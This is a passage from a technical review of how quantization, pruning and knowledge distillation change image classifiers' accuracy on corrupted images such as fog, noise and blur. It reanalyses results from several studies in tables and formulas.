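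It is less clear that 2-bit networks are especially fragile to corruption. ResNet-50 with LSQ loses 6.8 points on clean images and 10.7 on corrupted ones, a difference of 3.9 points. But ResNet-18 with DoReFa loses almost as much on clean images (8.8 points) as on corrupted ones (9.5 points), and this difference of 0.7 points is smaller than at 8 bits.

Xiao and colleagues consider this ResNet-18 an example of greater fragility because they measure the share of its clean accuracy that each network loses on corrupted images. This share rises from 53.9% at full precision to 62.6% at 2 bits. However, it would still have risen to 61.4% if 2-bit quantization had lowered accuracy by 8.75 points on both clean and corrupted images, so most of the increase comes from the lower clean accuracy.

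Da Silva and colleagues cite an experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, in which lower-precision networks did better than floating-point ones under several kinds of disturbance, including adversarial attacks.

### Which corruptions become harder?

Xiao and colleagues report that impulse noise and glass blur harm quantized networks most. On impulse noise, quantized ResNet-18s lose an average of 76% of their clean accuracy. But the full-precision ResNet-18 already loses 72%, so most of the loss occurs even without quantization.

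The table compares each DoReFa-quantized ResNet-18 with the full-precision version on the same corruption, to show what quantization adds. A negative loss means the quantized network did better.

| Test images | Full-precision accuracy | Points lost at 8 bits | Points lost at 4 bits | Points lost at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 39.6% | 1.9 | 3.3 | 12.1 |
| Fog | 36.8% | 1.2 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
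| Contrast | 34.3% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| Defocus blur | 28.3% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Impulse noise | 19.8% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.9% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| JPEG | 45.8% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| Brightness | 60.1% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Clean | 71.1% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Snow | 26.9% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Elastic | 38.5% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Glass blur | 21.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

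At 2 bits, pixelation has the largest added loss with both DoReFa and LSQ. Glass blur has the smallest of the 15 corruptions with DoReFa, even though full-precision accuracy on it is very low. Impulse noise, however, has the largest relative drop, because losing 10.5 points from 19.8% removes more than half of the correct answers.

The pattern at 4 bits differs from the one Hooker and colleagues found for pruning, where the largest losses were on noise. Across the three QAT methods, the 4-bit ResNet-18 loses only 0.1 to 1.0 points on Gaussian noise but 2.9 to 3.5 points in fog, and about as much as in fog or more on low contrast, defocus blur and pixelation. The engineer with the roadside camera would therefore have more reason to worry about fog with 4-bit quantization, and about grain in evening images with heavy pruning. However, the two studies used different networks and training, so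 confirming this would require testing both methods on the same network.

### Labels that change from frame to frame

A camera records sequences of similar frames, and a classifier is hard to use if its label for the same vehicle keeps changing. Xiao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C with sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually changes. Their measure is the flip probability, the chance that a network gives two neighbouring frames different labels:

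$$\text{FP} = P\big(f(x_i) \neq f(x_{i-1})\big).$$

The flip probability of ResNet-50, averaged over ten kinds of sequence, is 7.2% at full precision, about 8% at 8 bits and between 11.1% and 13.9% at 4 bits. The 4-bit networks change their predicted labels roughly 50–90% more often than the full-precision network, although they are slightly more accurate on clean images. With LSQ at 2 bits, the flip probability is 20.7%.

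Even very mild changes can have this effect. When only the brightness varies, the full-precision ResNet-18 assigns different labels to 3.9% of pairs of neighbouring frames. At 4 bits, this rises to 10–14%, depending on the method, while accuracy on images with altered brightness falls by about one percentage point or less. Accuracy may not reflect this instability because a flip from one wrong label to another doesn't change it, and flips between right and wrong can cancel out.

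### A large network with few bits, or a small one with more?

Quantized networks that take up the same amount of memory can have very different numbers of weights. ResNet-18 has a little under half as many weights as ResNet-50, so a 4-bit ResNet-50 takes up about as much memory as an 8-bit ResNet-18. With LSQ, the 4-bit ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a corruption accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 71.3% and 31.7% for the 8-bit ResNet-18. The difference of nearly eight points on corrupted images is much larger than any loss from quantizing to 4 bits.

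The result reverses at 2 bits, where a ResNet-50 takes up roughly as much memory as a ResNet-18 at 4 bits but is less accurate on both clean images (69.8% against 70.5%) and corrupted ones (29.6% against 31.0%). For these two architectures, the best use of limited memory seems to be the larger network at 4 bits. The larger network still needs more than twice as many operations per image, so this doesn't help if speed is the limit.

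### Adversarial attacks

Quantized networks often do better than full-precision ones under adversarial attacks. With the smallest perturbations Xiao and colleagues tried, ResNet-50's accuracy under a combination of attacks rose from 3.0% at full precision to between 7.2% and 13.7% at 4 bits. With larger perturbations, all networks' accuracy fell almost to zero. Some of the apparent advantage may come from gradient masking. Many attacks use the gradient, or slope, of the network's loss to find harmful changes, and rounding hides that slope. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) found that one gradient-based attack cut a full-precision ResNet-18 from 88.6% to 0% but left its 8-bit version at 87.9%. Under a strong salt-and-pepper noise attack, which doesn't use gradients, quantization improved two of their five ResNets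 and worsened three. Good results against gradient-based attacks therefore don't show that a quantized network will stay accurate on foggy or grainy images.

### Choosing a range without retraining

PTQ runs a small calibration set of images through the network and sets each layer's range from the activations they produce. The simplest rule, MinMax, spreads the levels evenly from the smallest of these activations to the largest. Other rules set the range to keep the rounded activations as close as possible to the originals, measured by mean squared error, cosine distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Unlike MinMax, they may clip a few very large activations.

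In *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the rules on ordinary test images. For a 4-bit ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 79.6% with MinMax and between 87.0% and 88.3% with the other three. For a 6-bit MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, all four rules gave about 70%. The choice of rule therefore matters much more when there are few quantization levels.

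A corrupted image can fall outside the conditions the engineer calibrated the network for. In an invented example, activations in one layer run from 0 to 6 on clear photographs, so at 4 bits MinMax gives 16 levels spaced 0.4 apart. Fog weakens the edges in an image, so the activations might now reach only 1.5. They would then fall on five levels (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6), one more than a 2-bit layer has. At 8 bits, the same foggy image would use 65 levels.

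If a quantized network's activation range ends at 6, noise might push some activations up to 9, and the network would clip them to 6. Clipping could cause errors even at 8 bits, because extra bits add levels inside the range without extending it. Fog and low contrast can shrink the differences between activations, which a network with few levels may then round away. Quantization should therefore add most to the damage from these corruptions at low bit widths.

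The same reasoning applies to QAT, since its learned ranges also stay fixed after training. It could explain why the 4-bit ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on fog, low contrast and defocus blur than on most kinds of noise. But Xiao and colleagues didn't report the activations that corrupted images produced, so their results can't confirm it.

Adding unusual images to the calibration set can also reduce accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues replaced some of the calibration images with randomly generated noise, average accuracy fell, and accuracy on some classes fell much more. The replacements were pure noise, so the experiment doesn't show what calibrating with noisy or foggy photographs would do.

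The 4-bit ResNet20 averaged 88.0% accuracy whether the researchers calibrated it with one image or 32. Using 32 images mainly made the result more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between random samples from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues describe their subject as worst-case performance, and in their experiments they test the worst class rather than the worst corruption. Going from 8 to 6 bits lowered MobileNetV2's average accuracy on ImageNet from 72.0% to 70.2%, while accuracy on one of the ten classes they list fell from 94.0% to 85.6%. Each class has only 50 test images, so the second drop represents about four images. Even so, an engineer whose classifier has three vehicle classes should check each one separately.

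### PTQ on images from another camera

Shen and colleagues tested 8-bit PTQ under a more realistic change of conditions than synthetic corruption. They used Office-31, a set of about 4,100 pictures of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The webcam images have low resolution, visible noise and poor white balance. They fine-tuned five ResNets on the Amazon pictures, calibrated them on the same training data, and tested them on all three sources.

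| Test images | Average full-precision accuracy | Average 8-bit accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90.0% | 88.5% | 1.5 |
| Webcam | 70.1% | 69.3% | 0.8 |
| SLR camera | 72.8% | 71.2% | 1.6 |

At full precision, accuracy falls by about 20 points from Amazon product photographs to webcam images, and quantization adds less than one point to that drop. Quantization lowers accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on the two unfamiliar sources, slightly less than on the Amazon photographs. These results give no sign that 8-bit PTQ makes the networks more fragile, but the Amazon test set has only about 280 images, so differences of a point are uncertain.

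Shen and colleagues conclude that post-training quantization is much more robust than filter pruning. When they pruned a ResNet-50 to about half its size, its accuracy fell by 2 points on pictures from Amazon but by an average of 13 points on pictures from the other two sources. The 8-bit ResNet-50 lost less than 2 points on those two sources, although it was a quarter of the original size.

The researchers write that they retrained the pruned networks "from scratch" on the office pictures. If that means they reset the weights, the pruned networks lost what the original network had learned from ImageNet, while the quantized networks kept it. Some of the 13-point loss could then be due to the retraining rather than the missing filters.

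Post-training quantization (PTQ) is riskier at 4 bits than at 8. In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022) quantized three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. With 8-bit weights and activations, the networks lost less than one point of accuracy. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, accuracy collapsed in about half the runs, even on ordinary test images. They excluded those runs from the rest of their analysis, so their finding of small losses applies only to the 4-bit networks that worked.

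### Vision transformers

All of these networks are convolutional, and vision transformers may respond differently to low precision. For each image patch, a transformer computes an attention weight for every patch, and a softmax makes these weights add up to 1. A common design has 196 patches, so if the weights were equal, each would be about 0.005. With 4-bit levels evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the smallest value above zero is 0.067, so all of these weights would round to zero. With 8 bits, the smallest value above zero is 0.004, and the weights would round to that instead.

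A patch that attends strongly to a few others would lose much less information. Fog or blur could plausibly make attention more even, because the patches look more alike, and rounding would then do more damage than on clear images. This is only a conjecture from the arithmetic, and quantization methods for transformers can preserve small attention weights by using a narrower range or unevenly spaced levels. The results for convolutional networks therefore may not hold for a 4-bit transformer on foggy images.

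### Combining quantization with pruning

Schwaiger and colleagues also removed up to 72.5% of their networks' weights and then applied 8-bit PTQ to some of the pruned networks. The combination lowered average accuracy by less than one point and caused no problems beyond those of the separate methods. However, compression changed the accuracy of some classes by up to 15 points, with no clear pattern in which classes it affected.

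Schwaiger and colleagues report no tests on corrupted images. An earlier master's thesis, *The Effects of Model Compression on the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwienbacher, 2021), also bases its main conclusions on results for individual classes and on saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision.

Da Silva and colleagues tested combinations of pruning, 8-bit quantization and clustering on corrupted images. Clustering replaces a layer's weights with a small number of shared values, here 16. They compressed three CIFAR-10 networks in 15 ways each, and 31 of the 45 compressed networks had a mean corruption error (mCE) at or below that of the uncompressed original. The share was the same on CIFAR-100. They conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness.

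Their results on clean images suggest a simpler explanation. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the 15 techniques have an average mCE below 100, and they are also the only ones with higher average clean accuracy than the uncompressed networks. On CIFAR-100, the two groups also match, with eight techniques in each. The table compares errors on clean and corrupted images for some of the techniques, with the uncompressed networks set at 100. The clean-error figures are ratios of averages, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

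| Technique | CIFAR-10: clean errors | CIFAR-10: mCE | CIFAR-100: clean errors | CIFAR-100: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit PTQ | 107 | 105.5 | 115 | 109.0 |
| Pruning | 80 | 88.0 | 97 | 98.0 |
| Pruning, then 8-bit PTQ | 86 | 94.0 | 108 | 105.4 |
| QAT, before conversion to integers | 79 | 88.1 | 88 | 94.6 |
| QAT, converted to 8-bit integers | 179 | 141.8 | 134 | 117.2 |
| Pruning and QAT, 8-bit | 80 | 88.8 | 95 | 97.3 |
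| Pruning, clustering and QAT, 8-bit | 87 | 92.1 | 102 | 101.2 |

Errors on corrupted images move in the same direction as errors on clean ones, but by a smaller percentage. Most of the techniques that improved both included further fine-tuning, so compression alone may not explain the improvement. Post-training quantization (PTQ) involves no such training, and on its own it made the networks slightly worse on both kinds of image.

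The worst network in the study is a ResNet-50 trained with QAT and converted to 8-bit integers. Its mCE of 201.7 means it makes about twice as many errors on corrupted images as its parent. It also makes about three times as many errors on clean images, where accuracy fell from 88% to 62.9%.

This failure looks more like a fault in the conversion to integers, or in its settings, than a general weakness of 8-bit QAT. QAT already simulates the rounding during training, so the conversion should hardly change the results. In the networks that combined pruning with QAT, average mCE on CIFAR-10 was 88.9 before the conversion and 88.8 after it. With QAT alone, it rose from 88.1 to 141.8.

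The exact size of the failure is also uncertain. Da Silva and colleagues report an average accuracy of 73.5% for the three converted QAT networks, with ResNet-50 at 62.9% and VGG-19 at 61.3%. For that average to be correct, MobileNetV2's accuracy would have to be 96.3%, which is higher than their best reported result for any network.

The comparison between PTQ and QAT on pruned networks is more useful to an engineer. Both versions are about 5.6 times smaller than the original, but QAT gives better results. On CIFAR-100, the pruned networks with QAT have an average clean accuracy of 70.5% and an mCE of 97.3, compared with 66.5% and 105.4 for PTQ. This advantage may come from QAT's extra fine-tuning as much as from learning to cope with rounding.

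## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's robustness to corruption?

A distilled student learns from its teacher only through the teacher's responses to a chosen set of images, so what it inherits depends heavily on the choice of images. Distillation seems to raise accuracy on corrupted images by about one percentage point or less when it uses the standard distillation loss, an ordinary teacher and clean images. Most of the larger gains come from experiments that altered the student's images or used a teacher trained on corrupted images.

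Researchers can compare a student with its teacher, with the same small network trained without a teacher, or with a pruned network of equal size. Most of the experiments below compare the student only with the small network trained without a teacher, or compare two kinds of distillation.

### What can pass from teacher to student?

The standard distillation loss trains the student to match the teacher's soft labels, which are its predicted probabilities for every class. Other losses also train the student to match the teacher's features, which are the outputs of its internal layers. With either kind of loss, the student learns to agree with the teacher on the training images but can still respond very differently to corrupted ones.

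Take images with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in clean images. Let the teacher's and student's outputs be

$$t(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2.$$

If both pixels are 0.4, both networks output 0.4, and they agree on every other clean image too. If noise then adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the teacher still outputs 0.4, but the student outputs 0.9. On average, independent noise in the two pixels changes the student's output about five times as much as the teacher's. If the whole image gets brighter by 0.1, both outputs rise by 0.1. Agreement on clean images therefore extends to changes in brightness, because clean images already vary in brightness, but not to noise.

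Some clean photographs are naturally grainy or hazy, so a student trained to match its teacher on clean images can inherit some of the teacher's robustness to corruption. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* that a student may inherit much of its teacher's resistance to adversarial attacks even when distillation uses only clean images.

Showing corrupted images to both networks would constrain the student more directly, but the student would then also copy the teacher's mistakes on them. Another option is to show the clean image to the teacher and a corrupted version to the student. The teacher then doesn't need to be robust, because it receives only clean images, and any robustness the student gains this way is not inherited from it.

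### Ordinary distillation on clean images

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019), in *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a CIFAR-10 network with 2.2 million weights into one with 0.7 million. They trained every student five times and tested it on all 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They measured corruption accuracy only on images whose clean versions the network classified correctly, so their figures are higher than ordinary corruption accuracy.

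The small network scored 74.4% on corrupted images when trained alone and 74.6% when distilled. The standard deviations between runs were 0.7 and 0.3 points, so this difference could easily be chance. Clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.3% with distillation. Five distillation methods that match features, or the relations between images, scored from 74.7% to 75.3% on corrupted images. The best of them, which trained the student to reproduce the angles between triples of images in the teacher's output space, beat the network trained alone by 0.9 points.

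The effect is more consistent in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026), which covers six teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity. Ordinary distillation lowered mean corruption error (mCE) in all six, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Without a teacher, the students' mCE ranged from 87.0 to 99.6, so distillation removed roughly 1–2% of their errors on corrupted images.

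Distillation seems to remove a larger share of the errors on clean images than on corrupted ones. *Efficient and Robust Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists clean CIFAR-100 accuracies for four of the same pairs. The first two columns below come from those accuracies and the last from the 2026 mCE scores.

| Teacher → student | Gain in clean accuracy, in points | Fall in clean errors | Fall in mCE |
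|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32×4 → ResNet8×4 | 0.8 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-40-1 | 1.6 | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 1.7 | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 2.6 | 8.8% | 1.6% |

The clean and corrupted results come from different training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that ordinary distillation passes on any special robustness. The students become slightly more accurate in general, and some of that improvement appears on corrupted images.

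Distilling from a poor teacher can reduce robustness more than distilling from a good one improves it. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* also tests a method that distills from an early checkpoint, a copy of the teacher saved partway through its training. On five of the six pairs, this gave a worse mCE than ordinary distillation. For a ResNet-18 student, mCE was 87.0 with no teacher, 86.2 with ordinary distillation and 90.9 with the early checkpoint. The paper's explanation is that early checkpoints rely too much on texture and background, and that the student copies this. If so, a student can inherit fragility while training on clean images, but an early checkpoint may also be a less accurate teacher.

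### Matching the order of the classes

Niu and colleagues argue that the standard loss asks too much of a small student. It tries to match the teacher's exact probabilities, which the student may lack the capacity to do, and in the attempt the student can lose the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes. Their alternative, correlation matching, replaces the Kullback–Leibler term with two correlations between the teacher's probabilities $p^t$ and the student's $p^s$:

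$$L = \text{CE} + \beta\,\big(1 - r(p^t, p^s)\big) + \gamma\,\big(1 - \rho(p^t, p^s)\big).$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 when one set of probabilities is a rising straight-line function of the other. The Spearman correlation $\rho$ uses only the order of the probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for bus, and the student swaps the last two. The Pearson correlation is still 0.95, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.5, so the Spearman term strongly penalizes the wrong order. The method gives more weight to the Pearson term on images where the teacher is unsure and to the Spearman term on easy ones.

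Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet8×4 student on five of the CIFAR-100-C corruptions, averaged over all severities.

| Test images | Standard distillation | Correlation matching | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.3% | 76.9% | 3.6 |
| Brightness | 64.9% | 69.7% | 4.8 |
| Contrast | 48.7% | 55.5% | 6.8 |
| Elastic | 55.3% | 59.6% | 4.3 |
| Fog | 57.6% | 63.8% | 6.2 |
| Pixelation | 45.3% | 50.4% | 5.1 |

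The average gain on corrupted images is 5.4 points, nearly two points more than on clean ones. As a share of errors, though, the two improvements are about equal (12% and 13%). Most of the gain on corrupted images could therefore come from the student being better overall, with perhaps some extra benefit on fog and low contrast.

This is still a large improvement for a method that uses only clean images. But the five corruptions don't include noise or blur, and the experiment covers one pair of networks. The corruption results also omit the teacher and the student trained alone, so they compare two distillation methods but don't measure how much either improves on training without a teacher.

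### Adding noise to the student's images

In a second experiment, Arani and colleagues showed the teacher a clean image $x$ and the student the same image with random Gaussian noise $\delta$. They call this soft randomization. With $S$ and $T$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities and $\tau$ for the temperature, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(S(x+\delta), y\big) + \alpha\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(S^{\tau}(x+\delta)\,\|\,T^{\tau}(x)\big).$$

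In the two-pixel example, this loss would penalize the student for weighting the pixels so unequally, because its output on a noisy image would no longer match the teacher's output on the clean one.

The table shows results for three noise levels. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Except for clean accuracy, each figure is again a percentage of the images that the student classifies correctly when clean.

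| Test images | No noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.3% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Glass blur | 48.8% | 54.9% | 72.2% | 88.1% |
| Motion blur | 77.0% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 80.6% |
| JPEG | 79.9% | 87.7% | 93.3% | 96.9% |
| Brightness | 97.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 94.2% |
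| Fog | 89.3% | 86.0% | 75.8% | 55.9% |
| Contrast | 78.0% | 68.4% | 59.1% | 43.3% |

Adding noise to the training images greatly improves the student's accuracy on noise, glass blur and JPEG compression, but greatly reduces it on fog and low contrast. This is plausibly because the student learns to ignore small differences between pixels, which are most of what remains in a foggy image. For the engineer with the roadside camera, a student trained with noise of σ = 0.05 would probably do much better on grainy evening frames and noticeably worse in fog.

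The average in the table overstates the benefit of strong noise. At σ = 0.2, the student still correctly classifies 86.6% of the images it got right before corruption, but it gets far fewer clean images right. Multiplying the average by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the student classifies correctly both before and after corruption. That share is 70.3% without noise, 77.7% at σ = 0.05, 72.8% at σ = 0.2 and 58.7% at σ = 0.5, the highest level tested.

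The test also overlaps with the training, since four of the 19 corruptions are kinds of noise. Those four account for about two-thirds of the improvement at σ = 0.05. Moderate noise still helps somewhat on the other 15, raising the share of images that the student gets right both times from 75.4% to 77.7% at σ = 0.05. Stronger noise does harm overall on those 15, lowering the share to 70.2% at σ = 0.2.

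It's unclear how much of this gain needs a teacher. The researchers also trained the small network on noisy images without one, but they don't report its CIFAR-10-C results. On clean images, the teacher adds 0.4 points at σ = 0.05 and 0.7 at σ = 0.2. The noise probably provides most of the gain, since distillation without noise hardly changed the corruption results. But noise and distillation could reinforce each other. Under one adversarial attack, the distilled student at σ = 0.05 was 15.6% accurate, compared with 0.4% for the network trained on the same noise alone.

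The researchers also varied the teacher's answers by training it with dropout, which switches off random units, and leaving dropout on during distillation. The student therefore received slightly different soft labels each time it saw the same image. Students taught by this "fickle teacher" on clean images scored between 74.6% and 75.1%, little better than with ordinary distillation.

### Mixup, cutout and CutMix

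*Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) combines distillation with three standard ways of altering training images. Cutout covers a square of the image, mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. The teacher and student both receive the original images for the distillation term. Only the student receives the altered images, and it learns these from the true labels, without guidance from the teacher.

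They distilled a ResNet32×4 into a ShuffleNetV1 and tested it on four CIFAR-100-C corruptions, again averaging the results over all severities. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Network | Clean | Frost | Snow | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 57.9% | 55.4% |
| Student trained alone | 70.6% | 51.4% | 53.5% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
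| Distilled | 71.9% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Distilled with cutout | 73.2% | 44.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Distilled with mixup | 74.7% | 56.4% | 60.2% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Distilled with CutMix | 74.6% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 51.4% | 52.3% | 52.4% |

Ordinary distillation raises the student's accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 points and closes less than a fifth of the gap to the teacher. This may understate distillation's benefit, because the researchers divided the teacher term in the loss by the number of classes. That made the student's confidence more realistic but reduced its accuracy on clean images.

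The teacher is more accurate than the student trained alone on all four corruptions, but its accuracy falls more from clean to corrupted images, by 23.8 points compared with 19.0. The student trained alone is therefore more robust as measured by excess error.

With mixup, the student matches its teacher's average accuracy on corrupted images but remains 4.5 points behind on clean ones. Nearly all of mixup's benefit on corrupted images comes from frost and snow, and it adds little to distillation on the two blurs. Compared with the network trained alone, the student with cutout scores 2.6 points higher on clean images but 2.7 points lower on corrupted ones. Clean accuracy is therefore a misleading basis for deciding whether to use cutout. The researchers suggest that cutout removes too much information, which lowers accuracy when corruption is severe.

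The comparison doesn't include a student trained with mixup but without a teacher. Wu and colleagues' work on dynamic sparse training found that mixup raised CIFAR-100-C accuracy by two to three points without a teacher. In this comparison, adding mixup to distillation gains 3.2 points, so most of that gain may not need the teacher. However, the two experiments used different networks and sets of corruptions, and the 2023 results don't include variation between training runs.

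### Teachers that have trained on corrupted images

None of the teachers so far had been made robust to corruption, so they had little robustness to pass on. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) test inheritance more directly in *BIRD*. They trained teachers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images with the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions, then used them to guide students on a harder dataset with only clean images. They tested the students on the four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

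A teacher that knows ten classes can't supply soft labels for a hundred, so BIRD matches the structure of the networks' internal responses instead. For a batch of images, let $U$ be a table of the teacher's responses at one layer, with a row for each image, and $V$ the same for the student. After centring each column on zero, the similarity of the two structures is

$$\text{CKA}(U, V) = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^{\top}U\rVert_F\,\lVert V^{\top}V\rVert_F},$$

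where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the standard definition. The paper prints both norms in the denominator squared, probably by mistake, since identical structures would then not score 1.

The formula amounts to a simple comparison. Multiplying $U$ by its own transpose gives a table of how similar each pair of images is within the teacher, and $V$ gives the same kind of table for the student. CKA is the cosine similarity of those two tables. If the teacher's responses to a van and a lorry are alike and its response to a bird is different, the student scores well by showing the same pattern, however many units or classes it has. The loss is

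$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\big(1 - \text{CKA}(U, V)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss.

The table averages the results over three architectures (MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet169). Accuracy covers clean and corrupted images together, except in the last column. "Hints" matches the values of the teacher's responses at the same layers. "Learning without forgetting" fine-tunes the robust network itself on the new dataset and penalizes changes to its final features.

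| Teacher's data → student's data | Accuracy before transfer | Hints | Learning without forgetting | BIRD | Change in clean accuracy with BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | +0.3 | +2.2 | +4.5 | −2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 21.3% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +3.0 | −3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 21.3% | +0.3 | +3.3 | +4.4 | −2.8 |

BIRD raises every student's accuracy on clean and corrupted images combined, even though accuracy on clean images falls by two to four points. The gain on corrupted images alone must therefore be slightly larger than the combined gain. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 16% over the next best method, which can't mean percentage points because the largest lead in the main results is 2.8 points.

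These results show that a student distilled on clean images can inherit robustness from a robust teacher. One of the methods that Arani and colleagues tested also makes the student reproduce the teacher's pairwise similarities, but with an ordinary teacher it added only about half a point on corrupted images. This difference hints that the teacher's own robustness matters, although the datasets and measures differ, so it isn't a controlled comparison.

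In a further experiment, Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained 144 teachers on random subsets of the corruptions and used each to guide ResNet50 students on three datasets. Three properties of the teacher explained 74–86% of the variation in the students' results. The best single predictor was how informative the teacher's features remained on corrupted images, which alone explained more than half of the variation. The students therefore seem to benefit from their teachers' robustness in particular.

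The four test corruptions closely resemble the 15 that the teachers trained on. Speckle noise is similar to the other kinds of noise, and Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur. The students never trained on corrupted images, but the researchers used some corrupted images to decide which layers to match. They report that choosing a nearby layer makes little difference.

Training the student directly on corrupted images works much better than BIRD. BIRD recovered 33%, 16% and 23% of the gap between the original student and one trained with corruptions, in the order of the table. These percentages imply that direct training would add about 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 19 on TinyImageNet. An engineer who can run the corruption programs on the student's training images would gain little from BIRD. It is more useful for someone who has a robust teacher but not the means used to make it robust.

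BIRD doesn't test compression either, so it leaves open whether a much smaller student would gain as much. In its main comparison, the teachers and students appear to share an architecture, and in another experiment the students were up to 25 times larger than the teacher.

A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Most of the evidence comes from studies of adversarial attacks. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares many teachers and finds that even the most robust ones can produce students with poor robustness. The students' results show no consistent trend with the teacher's architecture, which counts against the common explanation that the student is too small to follow a large teacher.

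Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose a different mechanism. Some training images are too hard for the student to learn robustly. If the teacher's predictions on these images are confident, the student can match them only by memorizing irrelevant noise, which degrades what it has learned from other images. Less confident predictions do less damage. This mechanism may not apply to common corruptions, where the student doesn't have to resist a worst-case attack. But a larger teacher isn't always better there either. Niu and colleagues report that larger ResNets were more accurate on both clean and elastically distorted CIFAR-100 images, yet sometimes made worse teachers for a small ResNet14.

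### Large teachers and extra data

The best-known teacher–student gain on ImageNet-C comes from a method that doesn't compress the model. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), a teacher labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a student at least as large as the teacher trains on them with strong augmentation and other noise. The final network, EfficientNet-L2, has an mCE of 28.3 on the higher-resolution version of ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 for Hendrycks and Dietterich's ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A is 83.7%, up from an earlier best of 61.0%.

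Model size, extra images, augmentation and the teacher's labels all contribute to that score, and some of the augmentations overlap slightly with the ImageNet-C corruptions. The comparison with ResNet-50 therefore can't show how much the teacher adds, or how robust a student small enough to run on a camera would be.

Extra images help only if the teacher labels them well. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (2021) tests object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Its method made a very small student of the detector YOLOv3 more robust to 15 corruptions. In a separate experiment with two teachers, distillation on images from the teachers' own training sets brought larger gains than distillation on a different collection. The paper suggests that one of the teachers was too weak to label unfamiliar images reliably.

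The natural teachers today are large models pretrained on huge collections of images, often with captions. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) is an attempt to pass their robustness on to other classifiers. If a small student of such a model scores well on ImageNet-C, the score could come from the teacher, the augmentation, or images the student would not otherwise have seen. Isolating the teacher's effect would require a comparison with the same small network trained on the same images with the same augmentation, but without a teacher.

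A larger teacher also may not be much more robust. Wang and colleagues tested popular networks, from early convolutional ones to recent large pretrained models, on several sets of corrupted images. They found that robustness doesn't necessarily increase with network or training data size, and that the gains from large models are negligible relative to the computation they need.

### A distilled student or a pruned network of the same size?

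None of these distillation experiments includes a pruned network of the student's size. CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison, because the Livermore team's ResNet-18 keeps about 560,000 weights at 95% sparsity and Arani and colleagues' student has 700,000.

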